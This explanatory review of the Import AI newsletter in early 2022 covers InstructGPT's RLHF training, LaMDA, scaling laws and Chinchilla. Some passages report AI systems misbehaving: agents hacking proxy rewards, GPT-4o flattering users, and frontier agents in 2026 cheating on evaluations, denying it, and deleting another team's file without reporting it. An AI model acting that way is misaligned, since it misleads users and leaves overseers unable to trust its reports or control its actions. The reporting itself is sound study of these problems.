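# Import AI, January to March 2022: InstructGPT, Chinchilla and dual-use warnings

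## What Import AI was and what it reported in early 2022

Import AI is a weekly newsletter in which Jack Clark, a journalist turned AI policy specialist, summarises new AI research and comments on its political and economic consequences. Eleven issues, 279 to 289, cover roughly the first quarter of 2022. Issue 279 appeared on 10 January and issue 290 on 5 April.

Five developments from the same months mattered a good deal later. OpenAI released InstructGPT, a language model trained to follow instructions. Anthropic published "Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models", a paper Clark co-wrote. Researchers in drug discovery showed that their software could design toxic molecules. DeepMind presented Chinchilla, a language model smaller than its rivals but trained on more text. AI also came into use in the war in Ukraine. Only Chinchilla and Ukraine became items in the newsletter,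 both in April.

### Jack Clark and the form of an issue

Clark says he covered distributed computing for The Register, a technology news site, and then neural networks for Bloomberg. He became policy director of OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, an AI safety and research company. He describes the newsletter as an attempt to make a fast-moving technical field "legible" to many people, because he believes this will help societies stay stable.

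Clark also co-chaired the AI Index, a Stanford University project that measures the state of the field every year (*Import AI 288*). In April, Clark (2022) announced in *Import AI 292* that he was joining the US National AI Advisory Committee part-time and would keep his job at Anthropic. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, listed him among the committee's 27 members and as one of its own non-resident fellows. He was therefore reporting on an industry that he worked in and would soon advise the US government about.

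Most items begin with a headline and a joking subtitle, followed by a summary of a paper or announcement, a paragraph headed "Why this matters" and a link. The summary mostly relays what the researchers claim, and Clark usually gives his own opinion under "Why this matters". In *Import AI 289*, for example, he reported that Google had added automatic summaries to Google Docs, then remarked that most AI deployment looks like this, with mundane things around the world getting smarter.

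Abhishek Gupta of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute wrote the AI Ethics Brief, which ran in seven of the eleven issues. Each brief summarized a paper on ethics or policy, and the views in it are Gupta's. Every issue ended with a very short science-fiction story by Clark and a list of the things that inspired it. *Import AI 282*, for example, had news items by Clark, a brief by Gupta on the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's case against building AI to replace workers, and a story about robots that learn joy by being allowed to fail.

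### Some terms

Many of the items concern language models, which are neural networks trained to predict the next token, a word or a fragment of a word. They generate text by making one prediction after another. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its predictions. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and is Clark's usual point of comparison.

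During training, the network repeatedly assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters so that the token that really came next would have received a higher probability. The loss measures how badly the model predicts. In its standard form, it is the average of −ln *p* over a text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The loss on a single token is 0.69 if the model gave the correct token a probability of 1/2, and 4.6 if it gave 1/100.

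Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token of training text. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15 × 10²³ operations. Clark (2022), in *Import AI 281*, quoted 3.14 × 10²³. Size alone is a poor guide to training compute. According to the same item, Google's dialogue model LaMDA took more operations to train than GPT-3, 3.55 × 10²³, although it has only 137 billion parameters.

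Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In *Import AI 280*, Clark (2022) described a typical case in which researchers at UC Berkeley fine-tuned a general image classifier on 1,983 satellite pictures to spot solar panels on buildings.

### Issues 279 to 289

Clark (2022), in *Import AI 279*, began the year by arguing that large language models had become "a global phenomenon" and objecting to the habit of treating them as the work of a few big Western firms. He was writing about ERNIE 3.0 Titan, a model with 260 billion parameters that the Chinese company Baidu trained on a mixture of Nvidia chips and Huawei's own processors. Later issues give him some support, though their examples come from a fairly short list of places. He reported on Cohere, a Canadian company selling access to language models, and on BigScience, an international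 project training a model on a public supercomputer in France. He also covered Wukong, a set of 100 million Chinese image-and-text pairs for training models that connect the two.

Issue 280 (17 January) covers a study of AI agents that exploit badly specified rewards, and issue 281 (24 January) has the LaMDA item. In issue 280, Clark also raised a worry about benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare systems. He was describing SCROLLS, a new benchmark made of seven datasets that test understanding of long texts, including whole books. He noted that systems had recently saturated many benchmarks within months of their release, scoring so close to the top that researchers could no longer use the tests to tell good systems apart. He added that quick success on SCROLLS could mean better reasoning or a flaw in the test.

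Clark's most political writing of the quarter was about computing power, in issue 282 (1 February). Facebook had announced a supercomputer with 6,080 of Nvidia's A100 chips, due to grow to 16,000. Perlmutter, a US supercomputer that was then the fifth largest in the world, had about 6,000. Clark concluded that companies now had as much computing power as nation states, and that the result was "a dilution of political power from the commons". He expected this to get worse once companies had more computing power than states, because they could then run experiments before anyone else and so would keep taking over functions of government.

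The hardware comparison is striking, but it covers only one company's machine and one public machine, which isn't enough to compare a company with a state. The political conclusion is weaker still, because Clark supports it with the point about experiments but doesn't name any government function that a company had taken over in this way.

Access to moderately large models was spreading in early 2022, although few organisations had the machines needed to train the largest ones. *Import AI 283* (Clark, 2022), which was posted on 14 February but describes a release on the 9th as upcoming, announced that EleutherAI, an open-source research collective, was about to publish a model with 20 billion parameters for anyone to download. The model was out by issue 284. By issue 286, about two weeks after the release, a start-up called ForeFront was hosting it commercially and offering to fine-tune it.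 (Issues 284 to 287 appeared between mid-February and 14 March.) Clark concluded that OpenAI now had competitors in selling access to such models. But EleutherAI's model was about a ninth of the size of GPT-3, and Clark noted that even running it was a challenge.

Clark returned to those machines in three successive issues. In issue 285 he compared the political role of chips to that of petroleum in the twentieth century, after the Dutch equipment maker ASML reported that Europe's share of chip manufacturing capacity had fallen from 24% in 2000 to 8%. Issue 286 covers Singularity, Microsoft's software for running AI jobs across its data centres worldwide. Singularity treats hundreds of thousands of processors as a single cluster and regularly saves each job's full state, so that the job can move or restart without losing work. Clark asked what would happen if only private companies, tied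 to no single nation, knew how to use computation on that scale. In issue 287 he reported that the chip designer Graphcore planned a machine capable of 10 exaflops, or 10¹⁹ operations a second, for about $120 million. At that rate, which no real training run sustains, training GPT-3 would take about nine hours.

Issues 286 and 287 also record new organisations and new money in AI safety. Stuart Armstrong had left the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford to co-found Aligned AI, a company working on how to extend human values to new situations. Clark described it as part of a "flurry" of new safety companies, along with ARC, Redwood Research and Anthropic, and wrote that AI had entered a "multi-polar era" with new coordination problems. He did not repeat there that he had co-founded Anthropic, though the same issue opens with a post by a philosopher he introduces as his colleague.

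A week later he reported that the cryptocurrency firm FTX would give away between $100 million and $1 billion that year, and that its interests included prizes for work on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend). He took this as a sign that the field was "less blocked on funding than it is on talent". One donor's announcement was weak evidence for that, and FTX collapsed in November. The field was also small. Gupta's brief in issue 284 relayed an analysis in which safety papers made up less than 1% of all AI papers.

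Issue 288 (14 March) has the fullest version of the argument about concentration, in which the scarce resource is skill. Researchers from Tsinghua University, Alibaba, Zhejiang Lab and the Beijing Academy of AI had trained a model with 1.93 trillion parameters on a Chinese supercomputer with Chinese processors. They also showed that their software could handle models with 14.5 trillion and 174 trillion parameters, the latter a size they called "brain-scale". These were mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, so their parameter counts are not comparable with GPT-3's.

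Clark used the paper to criticise the West, where, he argued, a small number of private companies held the practical knowledge of how to train large models. He said universities were becoming irrelevant to frontier research, and the companies had little incentive to weigh national security against profit. He called this dangerous and gave BigScience as the rare exception. This argument is better than the one about Facebook's supercomputer because it includes a mechanism. People learn large-scale training by doing it, and only a few employers let them do it. The Chinese work partly supports the argument, since it shows that a mixed team of academic, state and company researchers could do the engineering. It does not show that the resulting model was any good, and Clark described the paper as basically an engineering summary. His criticism also applied to his own employer, a private company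 that trained large models.

The same issue returns to benchmarks with a study of 1,688 of them. Some showed steady progress, some had stagnated, and some had stagnated and then jumped. Only 1,111, or 66%, had results from three or more points in time. Clark concluded that about a third were "functionally useless", and his headline went further and called them meaningless. That does not follow, since a benchmark with few results may be new or just unpopular. The figure also has little to do with his main complaint, that the field was "smashing through benchmarks faster than we're creating them", because it measures how many benchmarks were neglected, not how many were saturated.

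Issue 289 covered a report on bias in AI from NIST, the US agency for measurement and standards. The report found that existing methods for measuring harm from large language models were imprecise and incomplete. Clark warned that developers would have to invest more in measurement before NIST began writing standards based on such methods.

### Coverage of the five developments

| Development | Date in 2022 | Item in issues 279–292 | Later issues, up to 299 |
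|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 27 January | None | No item |
| "Predictability and Surprise" | 15 February | None | A parenthesis in 294 (10 May) |
| AI in the war in Ukraine | From 24 February | 292 (25 April) | Item in 297 |
| Toxic-molecule paper | 7 March | None | No item |
| Chinchilla | 29 March | 290 (5 April) | Mentions in 291, 293 and 299 |

Clark (2022) covered Chinchilla in *Import AI 290*, a week after the paper came out, and was still using it as a point of comparison in *Import AI 299*. He was slower to cover the war in Ukraine. He first mentioned it on 14 March in the notes to the closing story of issue 288, where he listed fear of escalation among his inspirations. An item on the war followed six weeks later, about Primer, a company whose software processed intercepted Russian speech.

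*Import AI* never gave the Anthropic paper its own item. In *Import AI 294*, Clark (2022) mentioned it in passing as his own recent work while discussing Facebook's release of a large language model. Two passages briefly mention the method behind InstructGPT but don't name InstructGPT itself. The notes to the story in issue 283 list "Reinforcement learning from human feedback", which means training a model to produce outputs that a learned model of human preferences scores highly. Issue 292 mentions training with human feedback as one way to constrain language models.

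Another newsletter of the time, Last Week in AI (2022), led with InstructGPT on 31 January, four days after its release. On 21 March Liang (2022), in *Last Week in AI #159*, led with the toxic molecules and also covered a faked video of President Zelenskyy surrendering. Both lead stories were therefore familiar to people who followed AI news, so obscurity cannot explain their absence from Import AI. This is clearer for InstructGPT, because the two newsletters were drawing on the same week's news. Last Week in AI's InstructGPT issue also covered Facebook's supercomputer, and Clark's item on that supercomputer appeared the next day. Clark gave no reason in these issues for leaving InstructGPT out.

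## January: InstructGPT and training on human preferences

On 27 January 2022 OpenAI made its new InstructGPT models the default language models on its API, the interface through which customers paid to use GPT-3. OpenAI's announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), attributed the trouble with GPT-3 to its training, which had taught it to predict the next word of web pages rather than to carry out the tasks customers wanted. Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, reported an example from Jan Leike, an OpenAI researcher. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might reply with a request to explain climate change to a six-year-old, presumably because such requests tend to appear in lists on the web.

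Customers could work around this by writing a prompt whose natural continuation was the answer they wanted, for example by putting a few answered questions before their own. OpenAI wanted a model that didn't need such workarounds.

### The three stages of training

In March, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Researchers had developed RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games and later used it to train models to summarise text. OpenAI applied it to the full range of requests its customers sent. About 46% of these were for a piece of writing, 12% were open questions and 11% were for ideas. More than 96% were in English.

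OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to supply the human judgments. It chose them with a test that checked, among other things, whether they agreed with the researchers about which texts were offensive and which answers were better.

| Stage | What the labellers did | Training prompts | From customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fine-tuning on demonstrations | Wrote model answers | 12,725 | 11% |
| 2. Reward model | Ranked the models' answers | 33,207 | 80% |
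| 3. Reinforcement learning | Nothing | 31,144 | 100% |

In the first stage, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate good answers written by the labellers. The labellers had to invent most of the prompts for this stage, because few people sent plain instructions to a model that couldn't follow them. OpenAI then put an early model trained this way on its API, and the customers who tried it supplied most of the prompts for the later stages.

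The second stage produces the reward model. Labellers saw between four and nine answers to the same prompt and ranked them from best to worst. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36, so a single ranking gives a lot of comparisons. The researchers then trained a network with 6 billion parameters to read a prompt and an answer and give a single number, the reward *r*. For each pair the loss is

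−ln σ(*r*(preferred) − *r*(rejected)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).

The function σ turns the gap between two scores into a probability that a labeller will prefer the first answer. A gap of 0 means 50%, a gap of 1 about 73% and a gap of 2 about 88%. If the labeller did prefer the higher-scoring answer, the loss is 0.31 for a gap of 1 and 0.13 for a gap of 2. If the labeller preferred the answer that scored 1 lower, the loss is 1.31. Pairs that the reward model ranks wrongly therefore change it most during training. The loss depends only on the gap, so the zero point is arbitrary, and the researchers set it so that the labellers' own demonstrations scored 0 on average.

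The reward model picked the answer its labellers preferred about 72% of the time, nearly as often as the labellers agreed with each other (73%).

In the third stage the model from stage one receives a customer's prompt and writes an answer, and the reward model scores it. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation then adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No human looks at these answers. The reward is thus a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for what people want, and a model that searches for high scores may find answers that the reward model overrates. To limit this, the researchers subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the stage-one model. The quantity to maximise, for a prompt *x* and an answer *y*, is

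*r*(*x*, *y*) − β ln[π_new(*y*|*x*) / π_start(*y*|*x*)],

where π is the probability that each model gives to the answer and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made an answer 100 times more probable than it was at the start, the penalty is β × ln 100, or 4.6β. The answer has to earn at least that much extra reward to be worth the change.

The reinforcement learning run for the largest model took only 60 petaflop/s-days of computation (a petaflop/s-day is about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations), compared with 3,640 for the original training of GPT-3. OpenAI concluded that the procedure mostly "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had.

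### Results

OpenAI trained InstructGPT in three sizes, with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. Labellers preferred the smallest model's answers to those of the full GPT-3, which has more than 100 times as many parameters. They chose the largest InstructGPT over GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a carefully written prompt.

The test prompts came from customers whose data the researchers had kept out of training. But these customers had written them for early InstructGPT models, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so the researchers repeated the test on prompts written for GPT-3. The results barely changed. They also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of academic language tasks with instructions attached. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to these versions 78% and 79% of the time. Academic collections contain many classification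 and question-answering tasks, which made up only about 18% of customers' requests.

The evidence on truthfulness is mixed. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, such as summaries, InstructGPT made something up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, the researchers write in their introduction that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but in their results they call the improvement "small but significant". The 1.3-billion-parameter model used in the headline comparison did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

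InstructGPT's output was about 25% less toxic than GPT-3's, but only when the prompt asked for a respectful answer. Without that request the two models were about equally toxic, and when the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT produced much more of it than GPT-3. One would expect this from a model that follows instructions better, and it counts against calling InstructGPT simply safer. Leike told Kahn that someone could easily teach the model to be more racist or sexist.

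The researchers found that InstructGPT did no better than GPT-3 on bias. They tested the models on pairs of sentences, one of which fits a stereotype. An unbiased model should give both sentences equal probability. When the prompt asked InstructGPT to be respectful, the difference in probability grew. It isn't clear that the stereotyped sentences were the ones rated more probable. The models may just have become more certain in general.

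Training on customers' requests also made the models worse at some standard benchmarks, including reading comprehension and translation from French. The researchers called this loss an "alignment tax" and worried that developers would avoid a safety method that made their models less capable. To reduce it, they mixed ordinary next-token training on GPT-3's original data into the third stage. This reduced the declines on every benchmark they had tested, and InstructGPT then beat GPT-3 on one of them, HellaSwag. It still trailed GPT-3 on two reading tests and translation. Strengthening the drift penalty worked less well, because it lowered the reward substantially and never fully restored the lost performance.

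InstructGPT also hedged unnecessarily. When the researchers asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could predict this accurately and listed the factors involved. They suspect this was partly because they had told labellers to reward humility about uncertain things. The reward model may have learned to score hedged answers highly, which then trained the language model to hedge even when the answer was clear. If they are right, this is a small, harmless case of a model optimising a proxy reward instead of what its designers wanted.

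### Whose preferences?

Ouyang and colleagues question the common description of such training as aligning a model with "human values", because the preferences they used came from about 40 contractors. Most were English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and three quarters of the 19 who answered a survey were under 35. The researchers wrote the labelling instructions and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room, so the model also reflects OpenAI's views. The prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and for most of the project the company picked those customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees.

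During training, OpenAI told labellers to put helpfulness to the user first. For the final evaluation, it told them to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness, which the researchers say are what they really care about. This difference helps explain why InstructGPT usually complied with harmful requests.

OpenAI hired a second group of labellers who had produced no training data, and they preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the first group. This is good evidence that the model had not just learned the quirks of particular people, but weak evidence about the wider public, since OpenAI recruited both groups through Upwork and Scale AI.

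Disagreement is a harder problem, and more labellers would not solve it. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B. The reward model fits these preferences best when it scores A higher than B by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, which represents the split correctly. But the third stage maximises the score. If it does so fully, it multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(0.41/β). With an illustrative β of 0.1, the factor is about 58, so two answers that began equally likely end up at 98% and 2%, a far wider split than the 60% and 40% among people. Most comparisons in the InstructGPT data had only one labeller, so the researchers could not see where people disagreed. They accept that no one can train a system to suit everyone at once, and suggest models that different groups could adapt to their own values.

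### LaMDA and reward hacking in Import AI

Import AI had no item on InstructGPT, but two of its January issues covered related problems. Issue 281 discussed LaMDA, Google's dialogue model, under a subtitle about needing "a lot of humans to make a language model safe". Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) found in *LaMDA* that larger models held better conversations, but that size alone did much less to make them safe or keep their claims consistent with reliable sources. OpenAI came to a similar conclusion about size from its own experiments.

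Google had crowdworkers hold 6,400 conversations with LaMDA, totaling 121,000 turns. Other workers then judged whether each reply was sensible, specific and interesting. Google used all three measures because training a system on sensibleness alone risks making it very dull. A trivial program that replies "I don't know" to questions and "Ok" to everything else scores 70% for sensibleness, higher than some large dialogue models.

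Google used the human labels differently from OpenAI. LaMDA generates several candidate replies, discards those that a classifier trained on the labels marks as unsafe, and ranks the rest by predicted quality. It does not use reinforcement learning against a reward model. Picking the best of a few candidates can still select a reply whose score is too high, but it optimises the score less strongly than reinforcement learning, which keeps changing the model to raise it.

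Clark was most struck by LaMDA's ability to look things up. Google had trained it to imitate crowdworkers who checked claims with a search tool. Without the tool, LaMDA claimed that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired Miró, which the dates rule out. With the tool, it gave a true fact about her and a link. Clark predicted that within a few years everyone would have access to AI models that told them truthful things in natural ways, "the proverbial angel (or devil) on everyone's shoulder".

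Issue 280, a week earlier, covered a study that bears more directly on the third stage of RLHF. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), published on 10 January by researchers at Caltech and UC Berkeley, examines when a reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error to collect reward, exploits mistakes in the reward its designers wrote. The researchers built four environments: an Atari game, a simulation of blood-sugar control, a traffic simulation and a simulated epidemic in which the agent sets social-distancing rules. They wrote nine proxy rewards for these environments, each a plausible but flawed version of the true reward, then trained agents on the proxies and measured the true reward separately. They also varied how capable the agents were by changing network size, training length, the precision of the agents' actions and the noise in their observations.

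For five of the nine proxies, more capable agents earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In four cases the change was sudden, so a developer who watched the trend in smaller agents would have had no warning.

One of the study's authors explains the traffic case in a talk, *Aligning Massive Models*. The agent controls a self-driving car that is joining a motorway and is meant to help all the traffic flow. Its proxy reward is the average speed of all cars. A small network learns to time the merge so that nobody has to brake, and a somewhat larger one does this more smoothly. An even larger network finds that it can stop on the slip road and never merge. Suppose 20 cars on the motorway then travel at 30 metres a second while two stand still on the slip road. The average speed is about 27 metres a second, which is higher than if all 22 cars travelled at 25 after an orderly merge. But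 the true reward depends on journey times, and the cars on the slip road never arrive.

Clark explained the idea well but overstated the result. He wrote that greater optimisation power often hurt the true reward "in all cases", but this happened with only five of the nine proxies. He also misread the figures for a possible safeguard, software that flags differences between an agent's behaviour and that of a trusted agent. He gave its accuracy as 45% to 81%, but these figures are the probability that the software rates a misbehaving agent as more suspicious than a normal one. Guessing would give 50%, so the worst detector did worse than guessing, which strengthens Clark's conclusion that nobody could rely on such tools yet.

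None of the agents in the study was a language model, and their designers wrote the rewards by hand. RLHF learns its reward from people, which avoids some crude mistakes, but the learned reward is still a proxy. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a simple model of how this goes wrong:

*r* = α*q* + (1 − α)*s*.

Here *q* is how acceptable an answer really is, *s* is some irrelevant feature that labellers happened to reward, such as a confident tone, and α is the weight on *q*. With α = 0.5, a correct but plain answer with *q* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.2 gets a reward of 0.55. A worse but more confident one with *q* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.9 gets 0.70, so training favours it. The paper includes an example in which RLHF lowers the share of acceptable answers even though the reward looked like a good predictor during training.

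### From ChatGPT to the Frontier Hazard Tracker

OpenAI trained ChatGPT with much the same method as InstructGPT and released it ten months later, on 30 November 2022. freeCodeCamp's *AI paper review training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* credits InstructGPT with pioneering many of the alignment techniques used in ChatGPT and GPT-4. Everyone had such a model sooner than the "few years" Clark predicted, though ChatGPT also made things up.

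The method had a large public failure in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. It later wrote that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Some of its testers had felt that something was off, but OpenAI released the update because the standard evaluations and a trial with users looked good. This is close to the simple model above, with flattery as the irrelevant feature. It also shows that asking more people does not remove the problem, because ChatGPT's users far outnumbered the 40 contractors and their approval was still a poor guide to what was good for them.

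By 2026 the concern had moved from flattery to cheating by AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. In July the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it had found cheating in all its tests of what models can do. In its cybersecurity tests, a model has to find a hidden string of text by breaking into a simulated system under set rules. All five models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, took shortcuts or broke the rules, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that most of them would not admit it when asked. A score obtained by cheating may be a poor measure of the skill being tested.

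On 1 December 2026, the security company Gray Swan began publishing comparable figures in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a benchmark of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The benchmark covers 20 models and averages results over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

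These figures don't fit the headline of Clark's 2022 item, that bigger models are more likely to chase the proxy. GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the most capable models in existence, yet it cheated least. The comparison is not a clean test, because the models come from different companies with different training methods, whereas the Caltech and Berkeley researchers changed one thing at a time. But it suggests that a developer's training choices can outweigh the effect of capability. The figures also don't show where the cheating comes from. Developers now train agents partly on tasks that a program can check, so an agent may have learned to fool a checker rather than to please a person.

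## February to April: how far scaling can be predicted

InstructGPT's gains came from a different kind of training, not from size. But developers kept building larger models in early 2022 because they had a formula for predicting how much better a larger model would be.

### The scaling laws of 2020

The formula came from OpenAI. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes and found that loss falls as a power law in parameters, training text and compute, as long as none of the three is in short supply. For parameters the law is

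*L* ∝ *N*^(−0.076),

where *L* is the loss and *N* the number of parameters. Doubling *N* multiplies the loss by 0.95, and a tenfold increase multiplies it by 0.84. With logarithmic axes this is a straight line, and it held over several orders of magnitude. A developer could train a few small models, extend the line and read off the loss of a large model before paying for it.

The same researchers advised splitting a tenfold increase in compute between 5.5 times as many parameters and only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers followed this advice. GPT-3 and Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, were both trained on about 300 billion tokens. Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion parameters and was trained on 270 billion tokens.

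### Smooth loss and abrupt abilities

On 15 February, *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) argued that scaling laws gave developers a misleading sense of knowing what they were building. All 30 authors worked at Anthropic, and Clark was the corresponding author. They accepted that loss is predictable and tracks average performance across many tasks. This makes a large model a fairly safe investment. But nobody can predict which particular abilities it will have, so scaling laws encourage companies to build such models without helping them much to foresee the consequences of releasing them.

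The two claims are compatible because loss is an average over all kinds of text. Addition problems make up a tiny part of that text, so a model can suddenly learn to add while its average loss barely changes. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to weather, which is harder to predict for a single day than for a season.

The main example is three-digit addition. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of sums right, the 13-billion-parameter model got 8%, and the full 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. Gopher showed a similar jump on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on which guessing scores 25%. Versions with under 6 billion parameters stayed below 30%, and the full model reached 60%. These jumps look sharper than the evidence warrants. OpenAI trained no GPT-3 model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so the climb from 8% to 80% could have been gradual.

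Ganguli and colleagues also argued that some abilities stay hidden because nobody has prompted a model for them. Players of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, found that they could steer it to any subject, which gave them general access to GPT-3. To test the argument on a harmful ability, the researchers took records of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and had language models predict who would reoffend. They chose this task because they think no one should use language models for it.

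Accuracy rose with size, and the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time. COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk, was right 66% of the time. COMPAS wrongly predicted that Black defendants would reoffend 1.92 times as often as it did for white defendants. For the largest language model, this ratio was 1.5 when the prompt left out race and 2.21 when it included race. Its false positive rates were still lower than those of COMPAS for both groups, at 30% for Black defendants and 12.6% for white defendants, compared with 45% and 24%.

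An accuracy of 63% is poor, and the ability grew gradually, so this is not another example of a jump. But nobody had built these models to assess defendants, and they could still do it about as well as a product made for the purpose, with a similar bias. Their developers would not have known this without running the test.

The paper ends with five proposals. The first is to subsidise computing power for academics, for instance through national research clouds, which fits Clark's complaints in the newsletter about the concentration of compute. The second is for developers to pay people to attack their models before release, publish what they learn and offer prizes for finding faults. The third is for new forms of oversight, such as company board members who represent civil society, and government support for auditing. The fourth is research into tools that search for unknown abilities instead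 of scoring known ones, and the fifth is a systematic study of when abrupt jumps occur and whether anything predicts them.

### The dispute over the jumps

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many jumps in ability come from how researchers score the tests. Suppose a sum has a four-digit answer and a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The whole answer is then right with probability *p*⁴. Scores of 1%, 8% and 80% require *p* to be about 32%, 53% and 95%. The model has improved steadily, but a test that gives no credit for a nearly correct answer hides most of the early progress.

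"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" rescored GPT-3's arithmetic with partial credit, and the curve became smooth. It also found that two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for more than 92% of the abrupt abilities reported on BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks for language models. A harsh enough metric also produced jumps in image models that had shown none.

Jason Wei, who had helped popularise the idea of "emergent" abilities, replied that exact scoring is often the right choice, since a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) plotted performance against loss instead of model size. On some tasks, models stayed near chance until their loss fell below a threshold, even when performance was measured with smooth metrics.

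The objection weakens the claim that jumps are unpredictable more than the claim that they happen, because a developer who tracks *p* can predict the jump. OpenAI did something similar for GPT-4 in 2023, when it used models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute to forecast GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems. But this works only for abilities that someone has thought to measure, so it doesn't help with cases like the reoffending test.

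### Chinchilla

Both sides in this dispute relied on the smooth fall in loss. On 29 March, six weeks after the Anthropic paper, DeepMind showed that the 2020 advice on how to achieve that fall was wrong. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They used three methods to estimate the best balance between model size and the amount of training text.

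First the researchers trained each size of model for four lengths of time and picked the run with the lowest loss for each amount of compute. Next they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each. Loss is higher when a model is too small to make use of all the text, or so large that it can be trained on too little within the budget, so the losses form a valley with the best size at the bottom. Finally they fitted a formula for the loss to all the results.

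| Method | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for tokens | Best size for Gopher's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lowest loss at each level of compute | 0.50 | 0.50 | 67 billion |
| 2. Fixed budgets | 0.49 | 0.51 | 63 billion |
| 3. Fitted formula | 0.46 | 0.54 | 40 billion |
| The 2020 law | 0.73 | 0.27 | – |

The exponents describe how the numbers of parameters and tokens should grow with compute. Given 100 times the compute, an exponent of 0.5 for each means ten times as many of both. The 2020 law gives 29 times the parameters and 3.5 times the tokens.

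Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the difference mainly on the learning rate, which sets how far each step of training changes the parameters. Developers lower it gradually, and a model reaches its best loss only once the rate has come down. The 2020 study used one schedule for all its models, so losses measured partway through training made short runs look worse than they were. Most of its models were also very small, and the trend bends slightly as models grow. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues reproduced both laws and traced the difference to how the 2020 study counted the compute of the last layer, how long it took to raise the learning rate at the start, and settings that did not suit every model size. They found that the learning-rate schedule mattered little, so DeepMind's explanation was probably wrong,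 although its law was right.

The formula from the third method is

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b*,

where *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, since no one can know for certain how a text will go on. The second term is the cost of having a finite model and the third the cost of having finite text. The published constants are *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *a* = 0.34 and *b* = 0.28. DeepMind tested its findings by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on roughly the compute that Gopher had used.

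| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (*N*) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens (*D*) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Compute (6*ND*) | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Cost of finite size | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Cost of finite text | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Gopher's limited size added almost nothing to its predicted loss, while its shortage of training text added a good deal. Chinchilla's smaller size raises the predicted loss by 0.03, but its additional text lowers it by 0.09. By the rough 6*ND* rule, Chinchilla also used 17% more compute, but using that much extra compute to train Gopher on more text would have lowered its predicted loss by only about 0.01.

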